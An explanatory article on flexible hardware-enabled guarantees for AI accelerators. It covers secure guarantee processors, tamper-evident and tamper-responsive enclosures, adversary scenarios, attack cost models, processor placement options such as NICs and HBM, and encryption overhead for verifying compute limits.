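# Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: secure processors and tamper-responsive enclosures for governing AI accelerators

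## What a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a proposed security system for AI accelerators, the specialised chips, such as GPUs, on which developers train and run AI models. It adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to the accelerator. The guarantee processor is a small secure computer that observes or controls what the accelerator does, checks it against rules and signs statements about it. The secure enclosure is a physical barrier with sensors that surrounds both chips and reveals or responds to interference. Together they would let the owner of AI hardware prove facts about its use, or accept limits on it, even when the other party does not trust the owner and the owner does not trust them with its secrets.

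Suppose a developer has agreed with a foreign government to train no model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and the total used in training is a common rough proxy for a model's capability. After training a model, the developer wants to show that it kept to the limit. It could hand over its code, its logs and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), but these are what it most wants to protect. A rival government would have little reason to accept the developer's word instead.

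*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the hardware keep the count instead. Each guarantee processor would record how many operations went into every intermediate result, and would attach a signed receipt when that result moves to another accelerator. The processors would add up the receipts at the end. If three groups of accelerators contributed 3, 2 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would be 9 × 10^25, but only a signed statement that the model took less than 10^26 would leave the data centre. The government could check the signature without learning anything else about the model.

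A guarantee processor needs an enclosure because the developer being checked owns the device. Without an enclosure, an engineer in the developer's building could reset the processor's counter, feed it false readings, or read out its secret signing key and forge any statement. An enclosure alone is not enough either, because an intact seal shows only that nobody opened the box, and the hardware inside may still have been used for two months to train a forbidden model.

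Even with both parts, there are gaps. A developer could do some of the training on unmonitored chips and bring in the results disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues list this as an open problem, though probably a solvable one. The receipts also cover only the one model. To show that it trained nothing larger, the developer would need receipts for work adding up to the full capacity of its data centres. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting, and it can only work for data centres the government knows about.

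### The hardware

Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators at once, so the count has to track data across a whole data centre. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The run had 466 interruptions over 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. Any plan to seal accelerators into boxes has to account for such failures, because technicians need to reach the broken parts.

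An accelerator consists of a main chip and, beside it, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the model's weights and working data. A circuit board holds accelerators, ordinary processors and network parts. Boards sit on a tray, and trays stack in a rack. Nvidia's NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of the Blackwell generation, has 18 compute trays and 72 GPUs. Each compute tray holds four GPUs on two boards, with two ordinary processors to manage them. It also has four network interface controllers (NICs), which connect the accelerators to the data-centre network. Within the rack, the GPUs exchange data through dedicated switches over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection. The NICs carry traffic to other racks, a separate network leads to storage and the internet, and another lets operators monitor the machines.

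Bandwidth falls quickly with distance from the chip. Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes a second between an H100 and its HBM, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection towards the wider network. A guarantee processor close to the chip would have access to nearly all the data but would have to keep up with the higher rate. A processor at the NIC would have less data to handle, but much of the traffic inside the rack never passes through the NIC.

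### The cryptography

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Anyone can compute it from the data, the slightest change gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data. A guarantee processor could store the hash of a training set or of a snapshot of memory. If the developer later shows an auditor a file, the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the stored hash to check whether the data is the same.

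Signatures use a pair of linked keys. The private key should never leave the device, while anyone may have the public key. The device computes a signature from a message and its private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that message and that nobody has altered it since. An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, its software or the work it did. The recipient also has to know that the public key belongs to a genuine device, so someone, today typically the manufacturer, must publish a list of keys. For use between states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the factory publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them.

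Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Methods that use a single shared key are fast enough for the traffic between accelerators. Public-key methods are slower and are mainly used to send the shared key. One device encrypts the shared key with the other's public key, and only the matching private key can decrypt it.

All of this is standard and in daily use. It is doubtful whether a device can keep its private key from an owner with a well-equipped laboratory, and the mathematics does not help with that problem. The proposed enclosure would therefore erase the key as soon as its sensors detected an intrusion (zeroisation), after which the device could not sign anything.

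### Proving the past and limiting the future

The example describes verification, in which the developer makes a claim about work already done and the hardware provides evidence for it. Under enforcement, the device would block work that breaks a rule. It might halt a training run at 10^26 FLOP, or let it continue only if the developer had built in certain safety features.

Enforcement requires a much more capable enclosure than verification does. Petrie and Aarne argue that verification needs only a tamper-evident enclosure, which preserves signs of interference for an inspector to find. An owner who wants to appear compliant can't have large numbers of visibly opened devices. But an owner who has decided to break the agreement openly would not care about leaving signs, and would open the enclosures, cut out the guarantee processors and carry on training. To hold such an owner to a rule,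 the enclosure has to be tamper-responsive, which means it detects an attack as it happens and permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can bypass the rule.

There is also a political difference. Petrie and colleagues maintain that devices configured only for verification would give states no new coercive power. That seems a little too optimistic, because they accept that a government could compel owners to hand over statements, and proof is easier to demand when it is easy to produce. Still, a verification-only device would keep working if its owner declined to answer, which is a real protection. They also describe an intermediate option, a binding commitment, in which the owner voluntarily puts its chips under a rule that it cannot remove for some period and lets others check that the rule is in place.

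The guarantee is "flexible" because its rules would be software on a general-purpose processor. The people in charge of the rules could change a FLOP limit, or replace it with a test of the model's abilities, without making new chips. The guarantee processor would accept only updates signed by parties named in advance, who might be the owner alone or a group of states. When the guarantee is used for verification, owners can install updates when they like, because each statement identifies the rules it refers to. Enforcement needs some way to force updates, because owners would otherwise keep the old rules. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a compulsory update every three months.

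### Where the idea came from

Proposals to govern AI through its chips slightly predate flexHEG. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Kulp and colleagues, which dealt with chips under US export controls. The same month the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Aarne, Fist and Withers. Petrie and Aarne draw on both papers for the idea of a chip that needs periodic authorisation to keep running, and on the RAND paper for the idea of restricting which accelerators may work together.

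The original flexHEG concept, from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was much more ambitious. Several states would agree on rules, and each device would apply them on its own, using bug-free software and an enclosure that nobody could breach. Devices would not report to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also limit what future rules could contain, so that no later update could turn the devices into surveillance tools.

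The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) set two central requirements. There must be no technically viable way to bypass the check without making the device permanently inoperable, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without retooling the hardware. The memo listed four layers: the secure processor, the inputs that tell it what the accelerator is doing, tamper detection with self-disablement, and a power source that keeps these running if external power is cut. It aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues published an interim report the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), and the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated in its *Application Announcement* (2024) that it would distribute $1–4 million for such work. ARIA then commissioned a fuller three-part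 report, dated April 2025 and posted that June. The first part gives an overview, the second covers the technical options, and the third, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers international security.

The definition loosened between the interim report and the 2025 overview. Tampering originally wiped the secrets and destroyed the accelerator, but in the overview it wipes the secrets and destruction is optional. Automatic enforcement was the whole point of the original definition and is now one of several configurations, with pure verification as a major alternative.

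An appendix to the overview explains why, and it is unusually frank about the concept's limits, given that one of the report's four authors invented it. Chips cannot detect many of the things governments care about. A search for software vulnerabilities can help someone repair them or exploit them, and nobody can yet define the safety of an advanced model precisely enough for a device to test it when the owner is uncooperative. Some information therefore has to go to an authority, which rules out perfect privacy. The original concept also required everyone to trust that the checks, the update process and the enclosure were all essentially flawless, which no one could reasonably believe before the technology had been widely used. Early versions would therefore need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who has which chips and where. The 2024 memo had presented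 the absence of registers and inspections as a selling point.

The limits on future rules had a different problem. Forbidding an update that makes devices "phone home" requires a definition of phoning home in a formal language, and a bottom layer of software that applies the definition, can never change, and is right the first time. Even then, those who set the rules might choose not to limit their own power. Petrie and colleagues also thought that states could see binding rules as a breach of sovereignty, and that an agreement built on them could be less stable than one built on verification. They concluded that the best way to keep the spirit of the original is probably to have no forced updates and no enforcement, except perhaps of commitments that owners choose to make.

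Dalrymple has kept to a stricter definition. In a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG*, he set out requirements that a device must meet to qualify. These include that it must protect the owner's data whatever later updates contain, work without any outgoing connection, allow rules to change as often as every ten minutes, and be able to rule out some future rules permanently. He divided the design into six smaller problems and said that not all of them were completely solved. Later work such as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) has adopted the wider definition, which is more useful for judging hardware that someone might build soon.

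### What the design has to achieve, and what exists

Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for the full system. To support guarantees about past and future work, it must run general-purpose logic, read data about the accelerator's workload, keep accurate time, control the accelerator and check rules automatically. For security, it must withstand remote and physical attacks and protect data in storage and in transit. Only authorised parties may update it. It must contain no backdoors for surveillance or control and no deliberate weaknesses, and outsiders must be able to confirm that it works as described.

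The longest group, nine of the 25, concerns the burden on developers. The additions have to fit existing racks and cooling, draw little power, rarely raise false alarms, and leave the network and programmers' daily work largely unchanged. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, 5% where regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level backing. The last group concerns timing. The system should work with different makes of accelerator, be installable at short notice, and be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks optimistic for the full design.

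These goals conflict. Building the guarantee processor deep into the accelerator makes it harder to remove but also harder for outsiders to audit. An enclosure that never opens is the most secure, but the hardware inside it can't be repaired.

Parts of the system already exist. Confidential computing, a set of commercial hardware features, isolates and encrypts a workload and supplies signed statements about the software running it. In April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its version would survive sophisticated physical tampering. Companies sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small cryptographic devices, which give off far less heat than an accelerator drawing up to 1,200 watts. One flexHEG prototype works from fine-grained measurements of power use. In their interim report, Petrie and colleagues also described work on a proof of concept that would use off-the-shelf components and cost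 under $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete system, with an auditable guarantee processor that automatically checks large workloads inside an enclosure that protects a frontier accelerator from attack by a determined state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still classed attestation of that strength as research and development, and described the gap between it and commercial products as "substantial but … narrowing".

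## Deciding what must be guaranteed, and against whom

A designer has to decide first what the device must guarantee and who would try to break the guarantee. An enclosure that stops a company from under-reporting its training runs with the help of a few trusted employees may do little against a state that has withdrawn from a treaty and can use its national laboratories. The choice is also hard to correct later, because a flaw in the security hardware could mean replacing millions of expensive chips, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out.

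Much depends on whether the adversary minds being discovered. A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects to go undetected, while an overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne apply this distinction to four scenarios. In each row of the table, the requirement in the last column follows from the other columns.

| Scenario | Adversary | Access and staff | Devices to defeat | What the enclosure must do |
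|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | An AI developer, covert | Its own data centre, or remote access through a cloud provider; a few trusted employees | Many for a large training run, though only a few can go missing | Leave evidence for an inspector |
| Treaty verification | A state, covert | Physical access, advanced tools and perhaps a part in designing the device; possibly hundreds of specialists | Many to train a forbidden model, a few to fine-tune or run one | Leave evidence that a state laboratory cannot hide |
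| Treaty enforcement | A state, covert or overt | Physical access, with no need for secrecy if overt; possibly thousands of specialists | Thousands to millions | Disable the accelerator before the attacker can remove the rule |
| Protecting model weights | Outside thieves or a rogue employee | A breach of a data centre that runs the model, or an insider where it is trained; no staff estimate | Perhaps one | Erase keys and data before the attacker can read them |

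### Four adversaries

A company under domestic oversight has free physical access to the hardware in its own building, but it has to keep any tampering secret. Everyone who learns of the tampering is a possible whistleblower, so Petrie and Aarne expect only a small group to take part. It need not be tiny, though, since dozens of Volkswagen employees were involved in making cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. If inspectors visit at random, the company must either hide the marks of tampering or report the opened devices as lost, and it can't plausibly report many losses. It might prefer a firmware flaw that would look like an accident if anyone found it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise predicts that commercial cheats will mostly attack the logic rather than the physical device. A modest enclosure may therefore be enough for this scenario, and sound firmware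 probably matters more.

A state that is cheating on a verification treaty also acts covertly, because if it were willing to defy the treaty openly, it could stop supplying statements. It can still use far more people and better tools than a company, because its security services keep secrets as part of their job. It may also have helped design or manufacture the device, and could have left in a weakness that only its own engineers know about. Petrie and Aarne think such weaknesses may be very hard to guard against with confidence, particularly in parts whose correctness nobody can prove mathematically. They rely partly on rival intelligence services and surprise inspections to limit what the state dares to do.

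Enforcement changes the problem because the state may no longer care whether its tampering is discovered. It can take accelerators to a laboratory, destroy some while learning how they work, and then set up a production line to remove the restrictions from the rest. Petrie and Aarne say that the scale of such an operation would depend on how often the modification succeeds, what equipment is available, and how much time and money each device takes. A device that can switch off an accelerator is also a tempting target for sabotage. Petrie and Aarne describe how a state might plant a flaw that lets it disable a rival's accelerators, or that introduces small errors to slow the rival's work, much as the Stuxnet malware did to Iran's nuclear programme.

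When the purpose is to protect model weights, the owner shares the designer's goal and can add guards, locks and staff checks. But a thief may need to succeed only once, and finding a broken seal a week later doesn't recover a copied file. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which assumes attacks by states, tells buyers to specify tamper protection before the manufacturer finalises the chip's design. It also requires shielded racks for the systems that handle the protected models, because attackers can extract information from electromagnetic emissions without opening the box and triggering a tamper sensor.

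### Evidence or response

Tamper evidence deters only if someone inspects the device and someone can punish the owner. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2024), judged that tamper evidence could be sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible, and that stronger protection would make inspections less necessary. Tamper evidence does not deter an overt adversary, which can refuse inspections and has already decided to accept the punishment.

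The alternative is a tamper response. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a tamper-proof chip as, in effect, a tamper-evident chip with enforcement built in, and estimates that such a chip is one to five years away. The description is fair, but it understates how hard it is to add enforcement. An inspector can find a broken seal later, but a response has to act during the attack, possibly after the attacker has cut the power. It also must not destroy expensive accelerators by mistake.

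The response also depends on what the attacker wants. Erasing keys prevents false statements and stops a thief from decrypting the weights. But an owner who only wants an unrestricted accelerator may be able to run it without those keys, so enforcement also requires disabling the chip.

One accelerator can face several of these adversaries at once. If a treaty body verifies a developer's training runs, the developer will also want to protect its model weights from foreign spies, who could be among the inspectors. Tamper evidence would be enough to verify the treaty, but protecting the weights would require a device that erases its keys when someone tampers with it. Petrie and Aarne prioritize tamper evidence in their research plan partly because they expect commercial demand for weight protection to drive the development of stronger enclosures anyway.

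### When an attack pays

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack costs $50 million to develop and another $5,000 per device, and that each freed accelerator is worth $30,000 to the attacker. The attacker then gains $25,000 per device before development costs, so the attack is profitable only if it frees more than 2,000 devices ($50 million divided by $25,000).

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a related design, with thousands of small locks built into the chip, that aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The design is meant mainly to stop a secret non-state project with around $1 billion, and more ambitiously a state that attacks openly. In the paper's illustrative figures, the secret project would spend $100 million to unlock 10,000 accelerators worth $300 million. To remove the profit at that scale, the designer would have to raise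 the attacker's cost per device from $5,000 to $25,000. At $30,000, the attack would be unprofitable for any number of devices.

A tamper response can also make failed attacks expensive. If half of all attempts permanently disable the accelerator, an attempt brings in $15,000 on average and still costs $5,000. The attacker now has to attack 5,000 devices to break even, and unlocks only 2,500 of them. These figures assume that a locked accelerator was worth nothing to the attacker. If it was still useful for permitted work, each failure costs more.

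A covert adversary also risks a penalty if it is discovered. A 10% chance of a $500 million penalty has an expected cost of $50 million, which raises the break-even point from 2,000 devices to 4,000. In practice, the chance of discovery would rise with each device opened, making large-scale cheating even riskier. An overt adversary has already accepted the penalty, which does not increase as it opens more devices.

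The answer is very different when the attacker needs to break into only one device. Suppose a stolen model is worth $1 billion to a thief, who can get it by spending $50 million to develop an attack and $5,000 to carry it out on one device. Making each device a hundred times more expensive to attack, at $500,000, raises the total from $50,005,000 to $50.5 million, an increase of about 1%. Almost all of the protection comes from the cost of developing the attack, and a thief who can buy a finished method, or who already has the laboratory, avoids much of that cost.

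All of this assumes that the attacker goes through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne list six classes of attack:

- exploiting flaws in the firmware;
- exploiting badly specified rules, so that the device classifies a forbidden workload as a permitted one;
- physically tampering with the parts that apply the rules;
- using backdoors that someone inserted during design or manufacture;
- secretly changing how accelerators connect to one another;
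- attacking the systems that authorise the devices, for example by stealing their keys.

The enclosure mainly counters physical tampering. If the designer raised the cost of a physical attack to $25,000 a device, the attack would be profitable only if it were used on more than 10,000 devices. But a firmware flaw that cost the same $50 million to find and nothing to apply would be profitable above about 1,667 devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect physical tampering to be gradual and labour-intensive, but cannot rule out a software flaw that quickly compromises large numbers of devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states, because one backdoor could affect an entire production run.

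### How secure is secure enough?

Petrie and Aarne argue that a flexHEG has to make cheating not worthwhile "for most actors in most circumstances", with help from intelligence services, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. They do not require it to withstand every possible attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes a similar standard but varies it by adversary. Cheating should be more expensive than compliance for companies and well-funded non-state groups, while an attack by a state should leave evidence that others can detect.

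This standard is sensible and fairly convincing for companies, but much harder to apply to states. Companies have budgets and fear prosecution, and an accelerator with its restrictions removed is worth roughly what it can earn them.

Probably nobody outside a few laboratories knows what an attack costs. Petrie and Aarne accept that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say that the extra cost per device is difficult to estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more confident that invasive attacks do not scale. It calls it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, but gives no cost figures. Petrie and Aarne's overt state, with its thousands of experts and systematic process, would be attempting this. In the illustrative example, the break-even point is about 1,700 devices at a cost of $500 per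 device, and 50,000 at a cost of $29,000. Without a measurement of the cost, a designer can't use the standard to judge whether a particular enclosure is good enough.

A state may also value a freed accelerator far above its market price. If each one were worth $300,000 to it, the break-even point would fall from 2,000 devices to about 170. Even that probably understates the problem, because a state might break an agreement to gain a decisive lead over its rivals, which has no market price.

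Aarne and Petrie try to capture this in a simple model of two rival powers. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. W is the value of winning an AI race, p is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the power that cheats first goes on to win. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Cheating pays when

W × (1 − p) × q > 1.

With W at 1.5 and p at 0.1, a state would cheat only if it had more than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think verification could plausibly detect cheating quickly enough that a state would be very unlikely to have such a high chance. But if W is 2, the threshold drops to about 56%. They acknowledge this sensitivity and note that raising the risk of catastrophe to around 33% would bring the threshold back up.

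This result depends heavily on setting W to 1.5. Aarne and Petrie chose that value as a compromise between a state that is almost indifferent to further gains and one that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. They estimate that W for the second kind of state would lie between 2 and 10. Suppose detection were so fast that cheating gave no head start, making q 0.5. With p still at 0.1, any state whose W was above about 2.2 would expect to gain from cheating, so better tamper evidence could not deter it.

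Enforcement removes the option of cheating as long as the lock works, but a state that found a reliable way around the lock could gain a larger advantage than it would under verification. When a verification agreement collapses, the other side's accelerators are unrestricted, so it can join the race at once, which is dangerous but limits the cheat's lead. Under enforcement, the other side's accelerators would still be locked. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility may make states less willing to sign an enforcement agreement.

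## Choosing and placing the guarantee processor

An enclosure keeps attackers away from the guarantee processor, but an owner who can feed the processor false readings can make it sign false statements without touching its keys. The designer therefore has to decide where in the server to put the processor, as well as what it must be able to do. A processor close to the accelerator gets better data, but only the accelerator's maker can easily install it there.

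### What the processor needs

Petrie and Aarne's first requirement is reliable data about the workload. This could be the contents of memory, the instructions sent to the accelerator, the traffic between accelerators, the chip's own performance counters, or its power use. Combining several sources makes cheating harder, because the attacker has to falsify all of them consistently.

The processor also needs a clock the owner can't reset. Otherwise the owner could turn it back and keep using an expired permission. It needs a random number generator to make keys and to choose which parts of the work to check. An owner who could predict that choice could do those parts honestly and cheat on the rest.

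Secure boot stops the owner from replacing the processor's firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The manufacturer stores its public key in the device's read-only memory and signs the firmware with the matching private key. At every start, the device checks the signature and refuses to load firmware that fails the check. Rollback protection adds a minimum version number, so the owner can't reinstall an old version with a known flaw. An attacker with physical access may still get past the signature check by disturbing the supply voltage at exactly the right moment. Designers can counter this attack by repeating the check.

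The private key a device uses to sign statements needs stronger protection against attackers with laboratory equipment than the secure boot check does, because secure boot relies on no secrets stored on the device.

It is harder to say how fast the processor must be. A Blackwell chip has 192 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its arithmetic in parallel, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor should be able to redo the work of one of them. That is about 0.5% of the chip's work, and they think less might be enough. If a fraction p of the reported results is false, and the processor rechecks k results at random, its chance of finding at least one false result is

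1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to records of network traffic. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of discovery, regardless of the total number of records. A faster processor would discover cheating sooner, but its speed doesn't have to increase in proportion to the accelerator's.

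Rechecking has to allow for rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cankaya and colleagues point out that many systems already reproduce a model's outputs exactly if the hardware, software and number of requests handled together are the same. But a guarantee processor is different hardware, so it would have to imitate the accelerator's arithmetic or tolerate small differences, and an owner could hide information in the differences it tolerates.

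The processor should also be able to store months of logs. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that describing every operation would take 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator. Over 90 days that comes to about 78 gigabytes, which fits easily on an ordinary solid-state drive.

### Six possible locations

The table compares the main candidates. The last column gives only a rough order, because the time also depends on how willing the manufacturers are to help.

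| Location | What it can see | How easily an attacker could falsify its readings | Whose help it needs | How soon it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cores already on the AI chip | Nearly everything on the chip, including memory | With difficulty, as the signals stay on the chip | The chip's designer, who must sign the firmware | Potentially soonest, by firmware update |
| New block on the chip, or a chiplet beside it | Whatever the designer connects to it | With difficulty, though a chiplet has exposed connections | The chip's designer | Years, and only in new chips |
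| HBM with added logic | Weights and working data in memory | With difficulty, as it observes the memory directly | Memory makers and the chip's designer | Years, and only in new chips |
| NIC | Traffic to other racks, and perhaps HBM | With difficulty for traffic, more easily for HBM | The NIC's maker and the data-centre operator | Sooner than new chips |
| Server management module | Power use and the state of the board, and perhaps HBM | Fairly easily, as it is off the main data path | The operator, and perhaps the chip's designer | Fairly soon, as a replacement part |
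| PCIe card | HBM, if the accelerator permits it | Fairly easily, as requests pass through other components | The operator, and perhaps the chip's designer | Fairly soon, as an added part |

Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU. Some run the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver software and has access to everything on the chip. These cores could start checking workloads without new hardware. But the chip around them is proprietary, and a rival state would have trouble confirming that the firmware on it does what Nvidia claims.

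A new block on the accelerator chip could have a published design even if the rest of the chip stayed secret. The factory would print it from the same mask, or template, as the accelerator, so nobody could divert finished accelerators before the guarantee processor was added. A chiplet, a separate small chip in the same package, would be easier to reuse in other accelerators but easier for someone in the supply chain to swap. Writing about his embedded off-switches, Petrie warns that integrating security blocks takes nontrivial work from leading accelerator designers.

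Current HBM has little or no programmable logic, although Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some so that memory can do part of the computing. In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes putting an open-source chiplet under the memory stack. The chiplet would observe memory traffic directly, and could take snapshots, record the GPU's instructions and recheck random parts of the work. These checks would not depend on the main chip working as claimed. The design could also serve several makes of accelerator, because they share the HBM standard, and an attacker would have trouble reaching a chip buried under the memory.

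In theory, this is probably the best of the six positions. Its main weakness is that memory makers would have to change a product that is already difficult to manufacture. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that tapping the connection between an accelerator and its HBM would probably also be very difficult.

A server management module or a PCIe card would be much easier to install. The management module, called a datacenter secure control module (DC-SCM), plugs into the server and already has access to information such as power use. The NVL72 rack uses a slightly smaller version with the same electrical connections. PCIe is the standard connection for add-on devices, and each NVL72 tray has eight PCIe drive slots, some of which may be free.

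Either device might be able to read the accelerator's HBM through direct memory access (DMA), which lets one component read another's memory without involving the main processor. But the request passes through several components, and a sophisticated attacker could send back false contents. Petrie and Aarne also note that, as of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked such reads by third-party devices, so Nvidia might have to change it. Power readings are more dependable because falsifying them requires physical changes to the hardware, so even a module off the data path could provide a useful cross-check.

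### The interlock

A guarantee processor is much harder to deceive if the accelerator can't work without it. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component through which all data and instructions must pass on their way into or out of the accelerator. It could be a block on the chip, a chiplet, part of the HBM or a separate network device. In outline, it would work like this:

1. Before a job starts, the developer declares which devices will send data to which others.
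2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it will send to. It can use a local list, or ask an outside authority that also has to approve the connection.
3. The processor generates a random session key, encrypts it with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
4. During the job, outgoing data passes through a buffer. The guarantee processor can read the data there and record whatever the rule requires, and an encryption engine then encrypts it with the session key.
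5. The interlock at the other end decrypts the data, confirms which device sent it and passes it to its own accelerator.

A developer could use this to prove that a training run stayed within a fixed group of 1,000 accelerators. Any other accelerator might receive the data but could not decrypt it. To enforce this limit, the guarantee processor could withhold keys from an unapproved device or block the data altogether.

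The interlock lets the designer treat the accelerator as a black box, without understanding its internal circuits. Results are of little use to the owner until they leave the chip, and the interlock records where each input came from and where each output went. This should make it faster to support a new accelerator, and its maker could keep more of the design secret. Enforcing many rules also requires a record of the connections, because an accelerator in a forbidden training run may look, on its own, like it is doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

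The black-box approach is less convincing when the rule concerns the amount of computation. An interlock has access to the data entering and leaving the accelerator, but not to the arithmetic inside it. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can also use performance counters, the instructions sent to the accelerator, or power use to count FLOP. Using performance counters again requires trusting the accelerator. Instructions pass through the interlock, but they are good evidence only if the chip executes them as written. An interlock therefore provides strong evidence of how many accelerators worked together, but weaker evidence of how much computation each one did.

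An interlock can also slow the accelerator down, because the computation has to wait when the interlock falls behind, whereas a passive monitor would only miss some data. On an H100, an interlock at the memory has to handle over 20 times as much data as one on the connection towards the wider network. Space beside the chip is scarce, and placing the interlock farther from the memory adds delay. The designer may also have to replace the interlock as accelerators get faster. A simpler version would only read the buffer and leave encryption to other hardware.

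Accelerators often send the same data to many others, so each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. An attacker who breaks into one device therefore obtains the keys of every device that sends data to it, and could read or forge their traffic. Senders could expose forgeries by occasionally signing a hash of their past traffic with their private keys. Some network switches also add up the numbers passing through them, which they can't do with encrypted data, so they would need guarantee processors of their own.

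In *A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration*, Pauls, Haas and Verma present a chip layout with a similar arrangement. They treat an AI accelerator as a black box of unknown trustworthiness and put it behind a hardware gate, which allows only connections the operating system has approved. The gate takes up less than 10% of the accelerator's section of the chip. But this accelerator performs 32 billion operations a second, about 1/60,000 as many as an H100, and the gate is meant to protect users from an accelerator that may not be trustworthy. The layout is decent evidence that a gate can be small, but it doesn't show that one could keep up with a frontier accelerator or withstand an attack by its owner.

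### What a NIC can and cannot see

Petrie and Aarne think the NIC is the most promising component for third parties to modify. It already sits on the main path between racks, and it is typically simpler than an ordinary processor, which leaves fewer places for flaws. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 handles up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second and has programmable processors and encryption hardware.

Operators can also replace the NIC. Amazon fits its own NICs in its NVL72 systems, and its Nitro system already uses NICs as a security boundary between virtual machines. An outside team could therefore develop a guarantee processor without redesigning the accelerator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise expects fewer obstacles to monitoring at this level, where data rates are lower and specifications more open. However, large cloud companies have their own network hardware and protocols,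 which Petrie and Aarne expect would be costly to replace.

A NIC cannot observe much of the data that GPUs exchange. GPUs in the same NVL72 rack communicate over NVLink, so the whole rack is effectively a black box to the NIC. If an H100's NVLink and its connection to the wider network were both running at full capacity, only about 12% of the traffic would pass through the NIC. This matters little for a limit on how many racks may work together, but an owner could fine-tune a forbidden model inside one rack, leaving the NIC little to record. The NIC could try to read the HBM through DMA, but those readings could be falsified as easily as a PCIe card's.

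Choosing the NIC makes the guarantee processor easier to build but the enclosure harder. Data can also leave the rack through the separate storage and management networks. Unless guarantee processors cover these routes too, or the enclosure closes them, the NIC can only monitor one of several exits and can't serve as an interlock. The enclosure would also have to stop the owner from attaching extra accelerators to the NVLink switches.

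For a treaty about very large training runs, the NIC still seems the right place to start, because those runs need many racks and can't easily avoid sending traffic between them. If a better position became available, Petrie and Aarne expect that the circuit designs and software could be reused in the accelerator or its memory.

### The cost of encryption

An interlock that encrypts everything must do so at the speed of the connection. Petrie and Aarne base their estimate on AES-GCM, a standard method for encrypting data and detecting changes to it. AES-GCM uses the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits, which it combines with the data. Special hardware can generate this stream before the data arrives, so the encryption itself adds almost no delay.

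The method applies 14 rounds of four operations to the data, which Petrie and Aarne round to 50 operations per byte. The check against alteration takes about half as much again, for a total of 75. They compare this with the H100's top speed of 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit integers:

share of computing power = bandwidth × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic encrypted | Bandwidth | Operations needed per second | Share of an H100 |
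|---|---|---|---|
| All HBM traffic | 3 TB/s | 2.25 × 10^14 | about 11% |
| All NVLink traffic | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10^13 | about 3% |
| All PCIe traffic | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10^12 | about 0.5% |

The printed formula for PCIe repeats the HBM bandwidth by mistake, but the result of 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes a second.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the comparison is loose because an H100 reaches its top speed only on matrix multiplication, and its matrix units can't carry out the steps of AES. The percentages are best read as a rough guide to the extra circuitry and power a separate encryption engine would need, though an efficient engine might need less.

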